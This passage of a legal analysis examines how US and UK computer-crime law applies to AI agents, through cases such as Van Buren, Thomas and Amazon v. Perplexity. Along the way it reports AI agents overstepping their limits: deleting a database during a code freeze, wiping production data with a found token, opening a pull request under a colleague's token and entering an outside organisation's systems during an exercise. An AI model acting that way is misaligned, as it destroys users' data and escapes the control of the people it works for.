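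Nosal's trial court had also rejected the argument that the CFAA covers only people who get around technological barriers. It added that even if the law were limited in that way, the charges described someone getting around such a barrier. On this view, a person who logs in with someone else's credentials has bypassed a technological barrier, even though the computer worked as designed.

The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, describes the appeal in *United States v. Nosal* as a conflict between the company's "no" and the assistant's "yes". The majority let the company decide. Judge Reinhardt dissented because he feared that millions of people who share passwords against the rules of an employer or website would become criminals. In a passage that Courthouse News quoted, he said he saw no "workable line" between them and Nosal's partners. McKeown answered that the requirement of intent to defraud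 would protect families who share passwords. That doesn't fully meet Reinhardt's concern, because (a)(2) uses the same phrase without requiring fraud.

### The administrator's weekend: United States v. Thomas

Michael Thomas, who is not related to Justice Thomas, managed the computer systems of ClickMotive, a software and web hosting company, and had full access to its network. After the company fired a friend of his, he spent a weekend deleting more than 600 files, disabling backups, and changing the system that alerted employees to problems. He also altered a setting so that nobody could work remotely after the next restart. Then he left a resignation letter. ClickMotive spent more than $130,000 on repairs.

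A jury convicted him under (a)(5)(A), the offence of intentional damage. He argued on appeal that his job involved deleting files and taking systems offline, so he was authorized to damage the computer, and damage he caused as an employee could never be "without authorization".

The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, disagreed. In *United States of America v. Michael Thomas*, Judge Costa (2017) pointed out that "without authorization" describes the damage in (a)(5)(A), rather than the access as in most of the other offences. A person fully authorized to access the system can therefore commit the crime if he had no permission for "that particular act of damage". The court looked at the "expected norms of intended use" to decide what an administrator has permission to do.

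ClickMotive had no specific policy on deleting backups, and the prosecution did not produce the employee handbook at trial. Costa still ruled against Michael Thomas, writing that no reasonable employee could have thought he had permission to stop a company's backups or cut off its staff's access.

The decision largely answers the dissent in *Van Buren*, though it came four years earlier. An employee who deletes every file before resigning may escape liability under (a)(2), but he can still be guilty of intentional damage. The Supreme Court interpreted only "exceeds authorized access" and did not consider what damage without authorization means. Costa saw little danger to ordinary employees, because a person who breaks something by mistake has not damaged it intentionally.

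### A human contractor in the agent's place

The table gives the likely answer for a human contractor. It treats a login or token as a gate meant for particular people, as Nosal's trial court did in its second argument. The last column covers (a)(5)(A), where the gate doesn't matter.

| What the contractor does | If only technical limits count | If rules and instructions count too | Damage without permission |
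|---|---|---|---|
| Replit: deletes a database during a freeze | Within his access | Probably exceeds his access | Yes, if he meant to delete the data |
| Kiro: deletes a live environment using a role that is too broad | Within his access | Probably within his access | Unclear without knowing what the engineers approved |
| PocketOS: deletes production data with a token he found | Disputed | Probably without authorization | No permission, but doubtful intent |
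| GitHub: opens a pull request with a colleague's token | Probably without authorization | Probably without authorization | None reported |
| Outside organisation: breaks in and uses a password he finds | Without authorization | Without authorization | Possibly, for the changed settings |

A contractor working for Lemkin would have held a database password that kept working throughout the freeze, so no technical gate kept him out. But Lemkin had ruled out any change without his explicit permission. Unlike the rule Van Buren broke, this one prohibited the act regardless of the reason for it. If instructions count, the contractor was no longer entitled to alter the data. He could still read it, though, and it would be hard to call him an outsider. That rules out (B) and (C), and (a)(2) would require him to have obtained information. The charge that fits is intentional damage, which would be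 strong if he knew that the command would delete the records and weak if he thought the database was already empty.

The contractor in Kiro's place has the best defence. Amazon's engineers had let him make changes, and his role allowed the deletion. The role may have been broader than expected, but *Van Buren* gives little support for treating access granted by mistake as though it had been denied. Amazon has not published any rule that he would have broken. As for damage, Costa quotes a 1986 Senate report that treats acts "necessary to the repair" of a system as authorized. Deleting a live environment may have been a terrible way to repair it, but a bad repair is still quite different from Michael Thomas's sabotage.

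*Nosal* is the closest precedent for the GitHub token. The contractor has even less permission from the login's owner than Nosal's partners had, because the assistant had lent them her password, whereas Anthropic's employee had misplaced a token. Reinhardt's argument about consensual sharing would therefore not help him. But Korn/Ferry had locked Nosal's group out, while Anthropic's staff had asked for the pull request and might have given the contractor a login if he had asked. He could argue that he was allowed to use the system and had only used the wrong credential. I expect prosecutors would leave such a case to his manager, even if a court might find the access unauthorized.

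The break-in at the outside organisation is a simpler case. The contractor never had that organisation's permission to enter, and finding a password there did not give it to him. Because his access was without authorization, (B) and (C) apply to any damage, including careless damage. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a company could be liable under (B) for testing a model on hacking tasks with its safeguards turned off and some connection to the internet. That theory is plausible for break-ins, but it would not work for a deletion like the one at Replit, where the access was authorized. A human tester who honestly believed that the system was part of his exercise would have a defence based on intent.

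### PocketOS: the right key for the wrong job

In PocketOS's case, the contractor is working in staging when he finds Crane's token for managing web addresses and uses it to delete production data. Crane also ran the company that owned the data, so the wishes of the company and the token's owner could not conflict as they had at Korn/Ferry.

The defence would start with Railway's computers, where no gate was down. The token was genuine, and an account token covers deletion. Crane had intended it only for domains, but that was a limit based on purpose, and the Supreme Court had refused to make Van Buren a criminal for ignoring such a limit. Crane had told no one to leave the token alone, and he had let the contractor work among files that contained it. Engineers regularly use tokens they find in a project's scripts. If they needed permission for every token, much of the software industry would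 be at legal risk. Reinhardt had the same worry about shared passwords, and it has some force.

This defence wrongly treats the contractor as though he were Crane. Van Buren used his own login, and both sides agreed that he was entitled to retrieve licence-plate records. Nobody had given the contractor access to production for any purpose. He had permission for staging, and he got into production with a key that Railway had issued to someone else. In Barrett's example, an employee with permission to open Folder Y does not violate the CFAA by opening it for a bad reason. Production corresponds to Folder X, which the employee has no permission to open.

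A coding agent that finds a credential is in much the same position as a house painter who finds the owner's car key in a kitchen drawer. The painter has permission to be in the kitchen and perhaps to open the drawer. The key will start the car, and the owner never told him not to drive it, but it would be odd to say that he had permission to. If the owner had given him the key to fetch some paint and he had driven to the beach, he would be closer to Van Buren, who misused access he had been given.

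So if permission matters, the contractor probably acted without authorization. *Nosal* supports this because the Ninth Circuit reads "without authorization" to mean without permission, although its warning about back doors concerned people whose employer had expressly revoked their access. If only technical limits matter, the answer depends on whether a credential opens the gate for anyone who holds it or only for the people it was meant for. A court taking the narrower view from Barrett's footnote could find that the contractor had passed through an open gate.

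The intentional-damage provision, (a)(5)(A), would avoid this problem only if the contractor meant to cause the damage. Under *Thomas*, it wouldn't matter how he got in, and he plainly had no permission to delete the production data. But the agent, by its own unconfirmed account, guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. A contractor who made that guess would have intended to delete a test disk, which engineers do all the time. He would have been reckless about production because he sent a permanent deletion command without checking what it would delete.

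Recklessly causing damage is enough under (a)(5)(B), and even accidental damage is enough under (a)(5)(C) if it causes a loss. Both offences require access without authorization, so the contractor's liability for the damage depends on whether the token gave him authorization. His carelessness was no crime under the CFAA if it did, but otherwise he could be guilty even though he never meant to touch the bookings.

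The second answer seems better because it matches what people ordinarily mean by permission. It need not criminalize engineers who reuse a script's token for routine work. If their team tolerates the practice, they have permission in the ordinary sense, much as an administrator at ClickMotive had permission to delete old files without asking each time. Nobody has suggested that PocketOS had a similar understanding about deleting disks.

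## Amazon v. Perplexity: who is responsible for an agent's access

When an agent opens a system with somebody else's token, a court must first decide who accessed the system: the agent, the person who gave it the task, or the company that makes it. If a human contractor did the same, he would clearly be the one who accessed it, and the dispute would be about permission. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on an AI agent's access to a website, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*. The agent in *Amazon v. Perplexity* shops instead of writing code, but much like a coding agent, it acts through the user's login and takes its instructions from a model on a company's servers.

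### A shopper Amazon had turned away

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. Someone logged in to Amazon can ask the Assistant to find a phone charger and buy it. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a summary of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not authorized to use the store. Perplexity also declined to identify the Assistant in the user-agent string, the line of text that identifies a browser to websites, so Amazon could not easily recognise and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California law.

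On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order meant to last until the case is decided. She found that the Assistant entered accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's, and that Amazon was likely to win on that ground. The courts suspended the order during the appeal, so it never took effect (Ballard Spahr, 2026), although some reports describe Perplexity as having been shut out of the store for months.

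Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power ran a website that combined a user's social media accounts. With its users' consent, it had promotional messages sent to their Facebook friends, and it continued after Facebook told it to stop. The court held that once Facebook had objected, Power needed Facebook's permission as well as the users'. It compared Power to a man who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank. If the bank throws him out, he needs the bank's permission as well as his friend's to go back to the box.

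### Who entered Amazon's computers?

The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August. Judge Milan Smith, writing for the three-judge panel, decided that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, so he hardly needed to discuss permission.

The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer in a way it forbids. Smith read "whoever" as referring to a person and wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reproduces the statutory definition of a person that Smith cited, which expressly includes companies. Under Smith's reading, then, the Assistant cannot be the one who accessed Amazon, but Perplexity could be.

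To decide whether Perplexity or the user accessed Amazon's computers, Smith looked at which computers communicated with each other. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The browser on the user's computer then sends the requests to Amazon, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court had treated access as entering a computer system or part of one. Smith concluded that, under this definition, the user enters Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity does not enter them merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

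This also let him distinguish *Power Ventures* without overruling it. The earlier court had assumed that Power accessed Facebook and focused on whether Power was authorized. Power's own systems had also caused the messages to be sent. A 2022 trial court decision was closer to Perplexity's side. It found that BrandTotal's browser extension did not access Facebook by passively collecting data that Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant does more than that extension, but in both cases the company's servers never connected to the website's.

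Smith was also cautious because of the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity was breaking into Amazon, customers who asked the Assistant to buy something might be guilty of conspiracy or aiding the crime.

Civil-liberties groups had urged the panel to rule this way. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supported Perplexity in its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and three other organisations joined. According to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, the panel considered the brief's technical account the clearest it had. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union also urged the court to reject Amazon's broad interpretation, according to the Knight Institute's *Ninth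 Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. After the ruling, EFF called the result right both legally and technically because users operate the tool.

The result seems sensible, but the route the requests took is a weak reason for it. Suppose a man takes remote control of his neighbour's laptop and uses it to open her bank account. The bank receives requests only from her computer, yet most people would say that he got into the account. The Assistant is different because the customer asked it to shop.

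### What the ruling left open

Smith wrote that the panel did not "establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The decision covers this product's access under the two computer-crime laws, based on the evidence available early in the case. The panel did not decide whether the Assistant's access was authorized or whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. In a footnote, it added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

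The panel also left open whether a company's control over its agent could amount to entering the website's servers, and how much control that would take. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, another law firm's summary, lists greater control and direct contact between servers as facts that might have changed the outcome. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's post, expects courts to examine what these companies do for their users until they find some "currently invisible line".

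On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (Yona, 2026). The court rejected Amazon's latest bid on 10 September and left the panel's ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

The case went back to the trial court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted. If Amazon can prove this, it will undermine the fact that the panel's reasoning depends on.

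At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported on 1 December that the judge had since dismissed part of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead. Letting those claims proceed would fit the panel's reasoning if the mobile version contacts Amazon from Perplexity's own servers.

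### The same command from a different machine

Like the Assistant, most coding agents in the earlier episodes send their requests from the user's machine. When Claude Code runs on a laptop, the laptop contacts the database or cloud provider, and Anthropic's servers only supply the model's text. The request that deleted PocketOS's volume apparently came from the user's machine too, since Railway says the agent found the token there. By the panel's reasoning, PocketOS's own staff accessed Railway, and neither Cursor's maker nor Anthropic did.

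Replit's agent runs on Replit's platform, so Replit's computers sent the command that deleted Lemkin's records. OpenAI and Anthropic also offer coding agents that run in the company's cloud. These agents can connect to a customer's systems without going through the customer's own machine, which makes the AI company's position more like that of Power Ventures. Replit could not rely on the panel's test to stay out of the case, but it would still have a good argument that its access was authorized, because it hosted the application and Lemkin had signed up for an agent that could edit it.

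This difference is hard to defend. Whether Ana's agent runs on her laptop or in a data centre, she has asked for the same thing, the agent has made the same choice to use Ben's token, and the storage company receives the same token and command. Ana might not even know where the agent ran, since some products let a user start a task on a laptop and finish it in the cloud.

Who controls the agent could matter more for coding agents than for the Assistant. A customer who asks for a charger has specified most of what the Assistant will do on Amazon's website, but an engineer who asks for a fix in staging may have no idea which commands the agent will run. The panel noted that the Assistant cannot operate wholly independently because it relies on the user's direction and on instructions from Perplexity's servers. The less the user directs an agent, the harder it is to call it the user's tool.

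But that doesn't mean the AI company takes over control. Nobody at Anthropic saw PocketOS's problem or chose the deletion. Anthropic had trained the model and Cursor's maker had written its standing instructions, so both had some control over how the agent tends to behave, much as a carmaker controls how a car handles without driving it. To hold an AI company responsible for access, a court would need evidence of more direct control, such as a server-side rule that the agent should try other credentials after a refusal.

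### Whose errand was it?

In *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, the lawyer Zefang Wu (2026) proposes that courts stop asking where an agent runs and instead ask whose task it is carrying out. If the task is the user's, courts should presume that the AI company has the user's authorization. A website could rebut the presumption by showing that a particular access served the company's own ends. For instance, Perplexity could be liable as an intruder if it used a customer's session to collect prices for its own product.

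Wu takes this from the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. An agent has authority to do what the principal wants and whatever is "necessary or incidental" to it. The proposal also builds on the work of Orin Kerr, a leading scholar of computer crime, who argues that a company that sets up a login and grants someone an account gives rights to "the account holder and her agents". A customer can therefore have someone else use her account, at least for her own business. In *AI Agents and the CFAA*, a post written between the oral argument and the decision, Kerr (2026) called the Perplexity case important to follow even at the injunction stage.

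For shopping agents, the errand test works better than the panel's. It explains why the customer's request matters, and Perplexity couldn't change the test's result by moving the Assistant to another machine. But it gives websites less say than *Power Ventures* did. Wu accepts this and, since the customer's password remains valid, treats Amazon's objection as a dispute about which software a customer may use. Goldman is less sure and asks why the law shouldn't support a site owner who has clearly said no.

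The PocketOS incident raises a problem that shopping agents rarely do. The agent abandoned its task, or at least pursued it in a way nobody wanted, and there is no sign that it was serving the interests of Cursor or Anthropic, since neither company gained anything from the loss of a car rental database.

That absence determines the result under Wu's rule, because an agent's access is authorized to the same extent as the user's own would have been unless evidence connects it to one of the AI company's own objectives. If Crane himself started the agent, the deletion was authorized because he was entitled to delete his company's volumes. If an employee with access only to staging started it, the agent inherited only that access and the same deletion was unauthorized, even though the agent would have made the same mistake for either of them.

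The agency principle behind the proposal supports the opposite conclusion. Authority extends only to the purpose for which someone gave it, and nobody at PocketOS gave the agent a task that called for deleting production. An employee who did this would have exceeded his authority even if he had nothing to gain. Courts distinguish an employee's "frolic", an outing for his own purposes, from a detour on his employer's business, but these categories assume that the employee has purposes of his own. An agent that misjudges how to fix staging is closer to an employee who makes a disastrous mistake while doing his job.

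The best way to fix Wu's presumption would be to separate whether the access was authorized from whether anyone is liable for it. An AI company shouldn't be treated as an intruder merely because its product made a mistake while working for a customer, but that doesn't require treating the mistake as authorized. A court could find that nobody permitted the deletion, but that nobody committed the crime either, since no person intended the access.

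This approach also handles found credentials better. Anthropic's employee could give the agent her own right to open a pull request, but she had no right to open one under a colleague's name. Kerr's principle doesn't justify it either, because the agent was working for her, not for her colleague.

### Did anybody intend it?

If software cannot intentionally access a computer, a prosecutor has to show that a person intended the access. The agent's written reasoning about its plans cannot substitute for that person's intent.

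Courts have previously dealt with a program that acted on its own. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself across the early internet, partly by guessing passwords. He wanted to expose weak security and had tried to limit the copying, but the program spread much faster than he expected and crashed machines at universities and military sites. Morris argued that he hadn't meant to do any damage. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the appeals court for New York and neighbouring states upheld his conviction. It held that under the law of the time prosecutors had to prove he intended the unauthorized access, but not the damage.

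Morris was held responsible for his program's access even though he did not choose each computer or watch each password guess. So an agent's autonomy does not by itself clear the person who starts it. But Morris wrote his program to enter computers he had no right to use, while the PocketOS and Anthropic agents departed from the lawful tasks intended for them. Whoever started the PocketOS agent wanted it to work in staging, and Anthropic wanted its model to attack machines inside an isolated exercise.

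Congress has since divided the damage offence into intentional, reckless and merely resulting harm. The division matters because a person can intend to send a command without intending the damage it causes. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a civil suit in Georgia, a car owner complained that a software update from Porsche made his car's entertainment system restart over and over. A carmaker sends an update on purpose, but it has no reason to want a broken radio. Grigorev likewise meant his agent to run "terraform destroy", but not to destroy the course platform.

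That leaves recklessness, which usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. There is a strong case that running an agent with administrator rights and no approval step is now reckless, at least on a system that holds a lot of other people's data. The earlier deletions were widely reported, and Anthropic had disclosed the token episodes with Opus 4.6 before PocketOS lost its data.

But under the CFAA, recklessness applies only to the damage, and weak safeguards don't prove that the defendant intended the unauthorized access. A deployer who carelessly lets an agent access another company's server has risked unauthorized access, which is less than intending it. The case would be stronger against someone who had watched his agent take colleagues' tokens, knew it would almost certainly do so again, and deployed it again because he liked the results.

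Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI system caused the alleged harm autonomously. It applies to defendants who developed, modified or used the system. The law doesn't make them automatically liable, and they can still dispute what caused the loss, whether it was foreseeable and how much of it was somebody else's fault. If PocketOS sued Cursor's maker in California, the company couldn't argue that the agent had acted on its own, but it could still cite the token in the file and the three-month-old backup to dispute its responsibility for the loss.

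### Why the usual claim is for breach of contract or negligence

Hacking laws protect a system's owner from unauthorized access. In most of these episodes, the system's owner was using the agent. Amazon lost a cost dashboard, Grigorev lost a course platform, and PocketOS lost its bookings. If a court follows the Ninth Circuit and treats the user as the one who accesses the system, the alleged intruder and the victim are the same party in those cases.

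The victim could instead try to sue the AI company under the CFAA, but would have to show that the company itself accessed the system, which is difficult when the agent runs on the victim's laptop. The CFAA also excludes claims over negligently designed software, which would often be an obstacle to a complaint about a reckless agent.

A contract claim is the more natural route. PocketOS had agreements with Cursor's maker and with Railway, and the car rental firms had agreements with PocketOS. A customer can argue that the product did not do what the seller promised. Crane's complaint about Cursor's advertised guardrails makes this argument, as would a complaint that Replit had called itself the safest place for vibe coding. The usual obstacle is the contract's own terms, which commonly cap a software company's liability at the fees the customer has paid and exclude lost profits. The refund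 that Replit promised Lemkin might be close to all that such a contract allows.

A negligence claim depends on whether the company took reasonable care, for example by testing how its agent reacts to a login error. It doesn't require anyone to have intended the access, so it fits an agent's mistake better than a hacking charge does. But many American courts are reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, especially between parties who could have dealt with the risk in a contract. The defendant would also blame the customer for storing credentials carelessly and keeping poor backups. Crane would probably face both objections. The second would be weaker against his own customers if they sued him, because they had no say in where he kept the token.

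Contract claims can succeed where hacking claims fail. The Ninth Circuit held that hiQ had not accessed LinkedIn without authorization by copying public profiles. According to Ropes & Gray, the trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ. Amazon seems to have drawn the same lesson. Its amended complaint relies on contract law, according to Constantin. So does the notice it issued in September when it began blocking Meta's shopping assistant, Muse. In the notice, Amazon tells customers that an unauthorized agent breaches the conditions they agreed to.

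Hacking law becomes more relevant when an agent harms an outsider. The organisation that Anthropic's model broke into during the January exercise had no contract with Anthropic governing the test and had never authorized the agent's access. It could sue for negligence or for trespass to chattels, a claim for interfering with someone's property that courts have extended to computers. It might also invoke the CFAA, and if Anthropic's own servers carried out the attack, Anthropic couldn't rely on the design that helped Perplexity. The organisation would still have to prove that somebody at Anthropic intended the model to enter a computer without authorization, and the published account suggests that Anthropic's staff thought the exercise was sealed off.

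## The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act: authorization as the owner's consent

Under section 17(5) of the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person's access to a program or data is unauthorized if they aren't entitled to control that kind of access and have no consent to it from anyone who is. By contrast, the US Congress never defined "authorization", and since *Van Buren* American judges have asked whether a person can or cannot access the system. Under the British definition, a working password is at most evidence of what the owner agreed to. The owner can agree to less access than the computer allows, and can set that limit simply by stating it.

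Most of the companies in the earlier episodes are American, but the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* applies if either the accused or the target computer is in the country where he is charged. It covers an engineer in Leeds who breaks into a server in Virginia, and the reverse.

### What the Act forbids

Section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorized and the person knows it. The person doesn't have to succeed or have a particular computer in mind. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

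The Act gives "access" an unusually wide meaning that includes copying, using, altering and erasing data, so someone who wipes a disk without reading it has accessed the data. The CFAA's broadest offence might not cover the same act.

Section 3 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* covers any unauthorized act in relation to a computer. The person must know that the act is unauthorized, and must either intend to impair a computer, hinder access to data or make data less reliable, or be reckless about doing so. A temporary effect is enough, so restoring a database the next day doesn't undo the offence. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. Section 17(8) sets a similar test for consent, requiring it to come from someone who is responsible for the computer and entitled to decide whether the act may be done.

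Parliament added recklessness in 2006, late in the passage of an amending bill. In *The Computer Misuse Act 1990*, MacEwan (2008) feared "legislative overkill" because the international agreements behind the bill called for criminalizing only intentional acts. The change makes British law stricter for insiders than the CFAA, which holds them liable for damage only if they meant to cause it.

### Bignell: the right database for the wrong reason

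Mr and Mrs Bignell were officers in the Metropolitan Police. On six occasions they had computer operators look up registration and ownership details in the Police National Computer for private reasons. They knew that their Commissioner allowed its use only for police purposes, and they misled the operators about why they were asking.

A magistrate convicted them under section 1, but the Crown Court allowed their appeal. In May 1997, in *Director of Public Prosecutions v Bignell and Another*, the Divisional Court agreed with the Crown Court. According to the law report in The Independent, it did so because the officers had obtained access at an authorized level, though for an unauthorized purpose. The judges thought the Act was meant to stop people from breaking into computer systems, and in their view the Bignells had only misused data.

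Barrett reached much the same result 24 years later in the case of Van Buren, who had similarly looked up a licence plate for money, but the statute she was interpreting doesn't mention consent. The criminal lawyer J.C. Smith, whom MacEwan quotes, objected that permission covers what a person does as well as where he does it. In Smith's example, a visitor who is allowed into his study to read his books, but goes in to drink his sherry, has no permission to be in the room.

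### Allison: the right login for the wrong accounts

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reconsidered the question two years later in *Regina v Bow Street Magistrates ex parte Government of the United States*, usually known as *Allison*. The United States wanted to extradite a man named Allison for conspiring with a credit analyst at American Express in Florida. According to SCL's law report *RE Allison; v Bow Street Magistrates’ Court, Ex Parte Allison* (1999), the analyst's job was to work on the accounts of customers who owed the company money, but she could also open accounts she had not been told to work on. She passed details from those accounts to accomplices, who forged credit cards and obtained large sums.

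The lower courts followed *Bignell* and refused to extradite Allison on the charges of unauthorized access. The Lords reversed them and held that authority to open one piece of data isn't authority to open other data of the same kind. The analyst needed permission for the actual accounts she opened, and she knew she didn't have it.

The Lords also corrected the lower court's reading of "entitled to control access". In *Bignell* the phrase had come to mean being allowed to make the computer produce the data. The Lords said it means being entitled to authorize access, which an ordinary user usually isn't entitled to do.

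Even so, they called the Bignells' acquittal "probably right", for a different reason. On one possible view of the facts, the officers had merely asked operators to search, and the operators had stayed within their authority by answering what looked like proper police requests. MacEwan finds this unconvincing, because the operators didn't know the real reason for the searches. English law treats a person deceived in this way as an innocent agent and the deceiver as the offender.

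After *Allison*, *Bignell* therefore gives little support to a defendant who runs the search himself. An officer who looked up a permitted record for a bad reason could still argue that his case differs from that of the analyst, who opened the wrong accounts. But the Lords described the operator's own authority as permission to use the database for the purpose of answering proper requests. If a purpose can limit an operator's authority, it can presumably limit an officer's too. MacEwan reads the decision as supporting the conviction of officers who search the police database themselves for private ends.

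Van Buren ran the search himself and knew the rule, so an English court would probably have convicted him. The analyst's position in America is less certain. Her login gave her access to every account, and only her instructions put some off limits, so her position depends on whether instructions alone can limit access, which Barrett left open. Prosecutors could still have charged her over the forged cards.

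Read literally, section 1 makes an employee a criminal if he starts a game on the office computer knowing that his employer has banned it, because he has used a program without consent. This is the sort of result that troubled the majority in *Van Buren*. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act*, its guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, reduces the risk. Citing *Allison*, it says that an employee is guilty only if the employer clearly defined the limits of his authority. Prosecutors should look at the employment contract, but also at spoken advice and office practice. They must also consider whether a prosecution is in the public interest, and prosecuting an employee for playing solitaire plainly isn't.

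### A freeze that exists only in words

Suppose Lemkin had worked in Manchester with a human contractor instead of Replit's agent. The contractor's database password would have worked throughout the code freeze, but under the British definition that would do very little to settle whether the contractor's access was authorized.

Consent covers a particular kind of access, and reading data is a different kind from altering or erasing it. Lemkin could therefore let the contractor keep reading the database while forbidding him to change it, even without a technical barrier. His written instruction, in capital letters, should be good evidence of the limits on the contractor's access, since even a spoken instruction can be evidence of the limits on an employee's.

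The difference matters most if the contractor believed the database was already empty. In America he would have a good defence to a charge of intentional damage, but in Britain he would still have altered a database he knew he had to leave alone, which is enough for an offence under section 1. He could also be guilty under section 3 if he realised the records might still be there and ran the command anyway.

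The contractor's best defence would be that the limits were unclear. Lemkin had him rewriting pages on the day of the deletion. If he honestly took that work as permission for the database changes that went with it, he didn't know that he lacked consent.

He might also argue that Replit consented, since it ran the servers and had supplied the write access. Consent from any entitled person is enough, so this argument has some basis. But Replit provided that access so that customers could have their applications built, and there is no sign that it meant to overrule customers' decisions about their own records.

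### A token issued for something else

The PocketOS token is a harder case under American law, because a court might hold that a valid token authorizes whoever presents it. Under the British test, a human contractor who found the token would need consent from someone entitled to give it. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, and nobody had agreed that a contractor working in staging could use it to erase a production volume. The contractor couldn't rely on the fact that the token allowed deletions, just as the analyst couldn't rely on the fact that her login opened every account.

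He might argue that Railway had agreed, since it ran the computers and had built them to carry out any request with a valid token. A similar argument succeeded at first for David Lennon, who bombarded his former employer with emails. In 2005 a district judge found that he had no case to answer, reasoning that the server was there to receive email and so his messages were authorized. The Divisional Court disagreed and sent the case back, and Lennon pleaded guilty. MacEwan thinks the plea left the law unclear. Still, after that appeal it is hard to say that an owner has agreed to everything the server accepts.

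A contractor who deliberately used a colleague's GitHub token to file a pull request under the colleague's name, knowing that he had no permission, could in principle also face a charge under section 3 of the Act. The Crown Prosecution Service cites a 2002 extradition case, *Zezev and Yarimaka*, in which the court held that a false record of who sent some information impairs the reliability of the data. Few prosecutors would want to bring such a serious charge for minor workplace misconduct.

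### Nobody with the necessary knowledge

In the PocketOS and GitHub cases, the lack of consent is fairly easy to establish, but proving that somebody knew about it is much harder, even when the defendant is human. According to the Crown Prosecution Service, recklessness about one's authority isn't enough for section 1, and section 3 likewise requires knowledge that the act is unauthorized. A contractor who assumed that he could use any token in the project's files would be careless but not guilty. If he knew that he wasn't allowed to use the token, a mistake about which disk he was deleting wouldn't be a defence, because recklessness under section 3 need not concern any particular computer or data. His guilt therefore depends on what he knew about his permission, whereas under the CFAA it depends on whether the token gave him authorization.

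With an agent in the contractor's place, there may be nobody to convict. Both offences apply to "a person", which software isn't. They can cover someone who works through software, since section 1 applies to anyone who causes a computer to perform a function, and section 3 to anyone who causes an act to be done. A British prosecutor might not need to ask, as the Ninth Circuit did for Perplexity, whose computer contacted the server. But the person must have the guilty knowledge at the time he causes the function or act. As far as anyone knows, whoever asked for a fix in staging didn't know that the agent would use Crane's token. Anthropic described its model as aware that the GitHub token belonged to someone else, but that doesn't mean the employee knew.

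The doctrine of innocent agency doesn't solve this problem. It applies to people like the Bignells, who knew what was wrong with the search when the operators did not, but in the agent cases the person giving the instructions is usually innocent.

Some users face no risk, because the definition excludes anyone entitled to control the access. Grigorev owned the course platform, so he could not have accessed it without authorization, even if he had deleted it on purpose. Amazon's engineers didn't own Cost Explorer, but they apparently had their employer's permission to make changes.

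A deployer who is reckless about what his agent destroys commits an offence under section 3 only if he also knows that the act he is causing is unauthorized. A conviction is more realistic where the user knows this, for instance because he told the agent to get into a competitor's database or approved a request to use a colleague's token after the colleague had refused.

### British officials on AI and the Act

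The text of the Act's offences, as published in August 2026, contained no provision about AI agents. The latest amendment noted in that text took effect in February 2023 and concerned magistrates' sentencing powers.

The government promised a reform with the King's Speech in May 2026, according to The Record's *UK moves to shield security researchers in cybercrime law overhaul*. Computer Weekly quoted industry figures who welcomed its inclusion in a National Security Bill. One of them, Sabeen Malik of the security company Rapid7, said the Act's broad access provisions had never been designed for defenders who test systems with AI agents. The reform would give security researchers a legal defence, but The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reported that people briefed on the plan expected it to protect very few researchers. The defence would do little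 for an engineer whose agent picks up a token while repairing a website.

In February 2026 the Home Office received a parliamentary question about updating the Act to remove limits on security professionals' use of AI tools (Parallel Parliament, *Cybersecurity*, 2026). The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the government was reviewing the Act and would report on its proposals in due course. His answer didn't mention AI or address who is liable when an agent oversteps.

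According to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026), the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on computer security, warned in August that agents can carry out unintended or unsanctioned activity. It urged organisations to limit agents' access, monitor what they do and keep the ability to shut them down.

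## What least-privilege setups prevent, and how they change the legal answer

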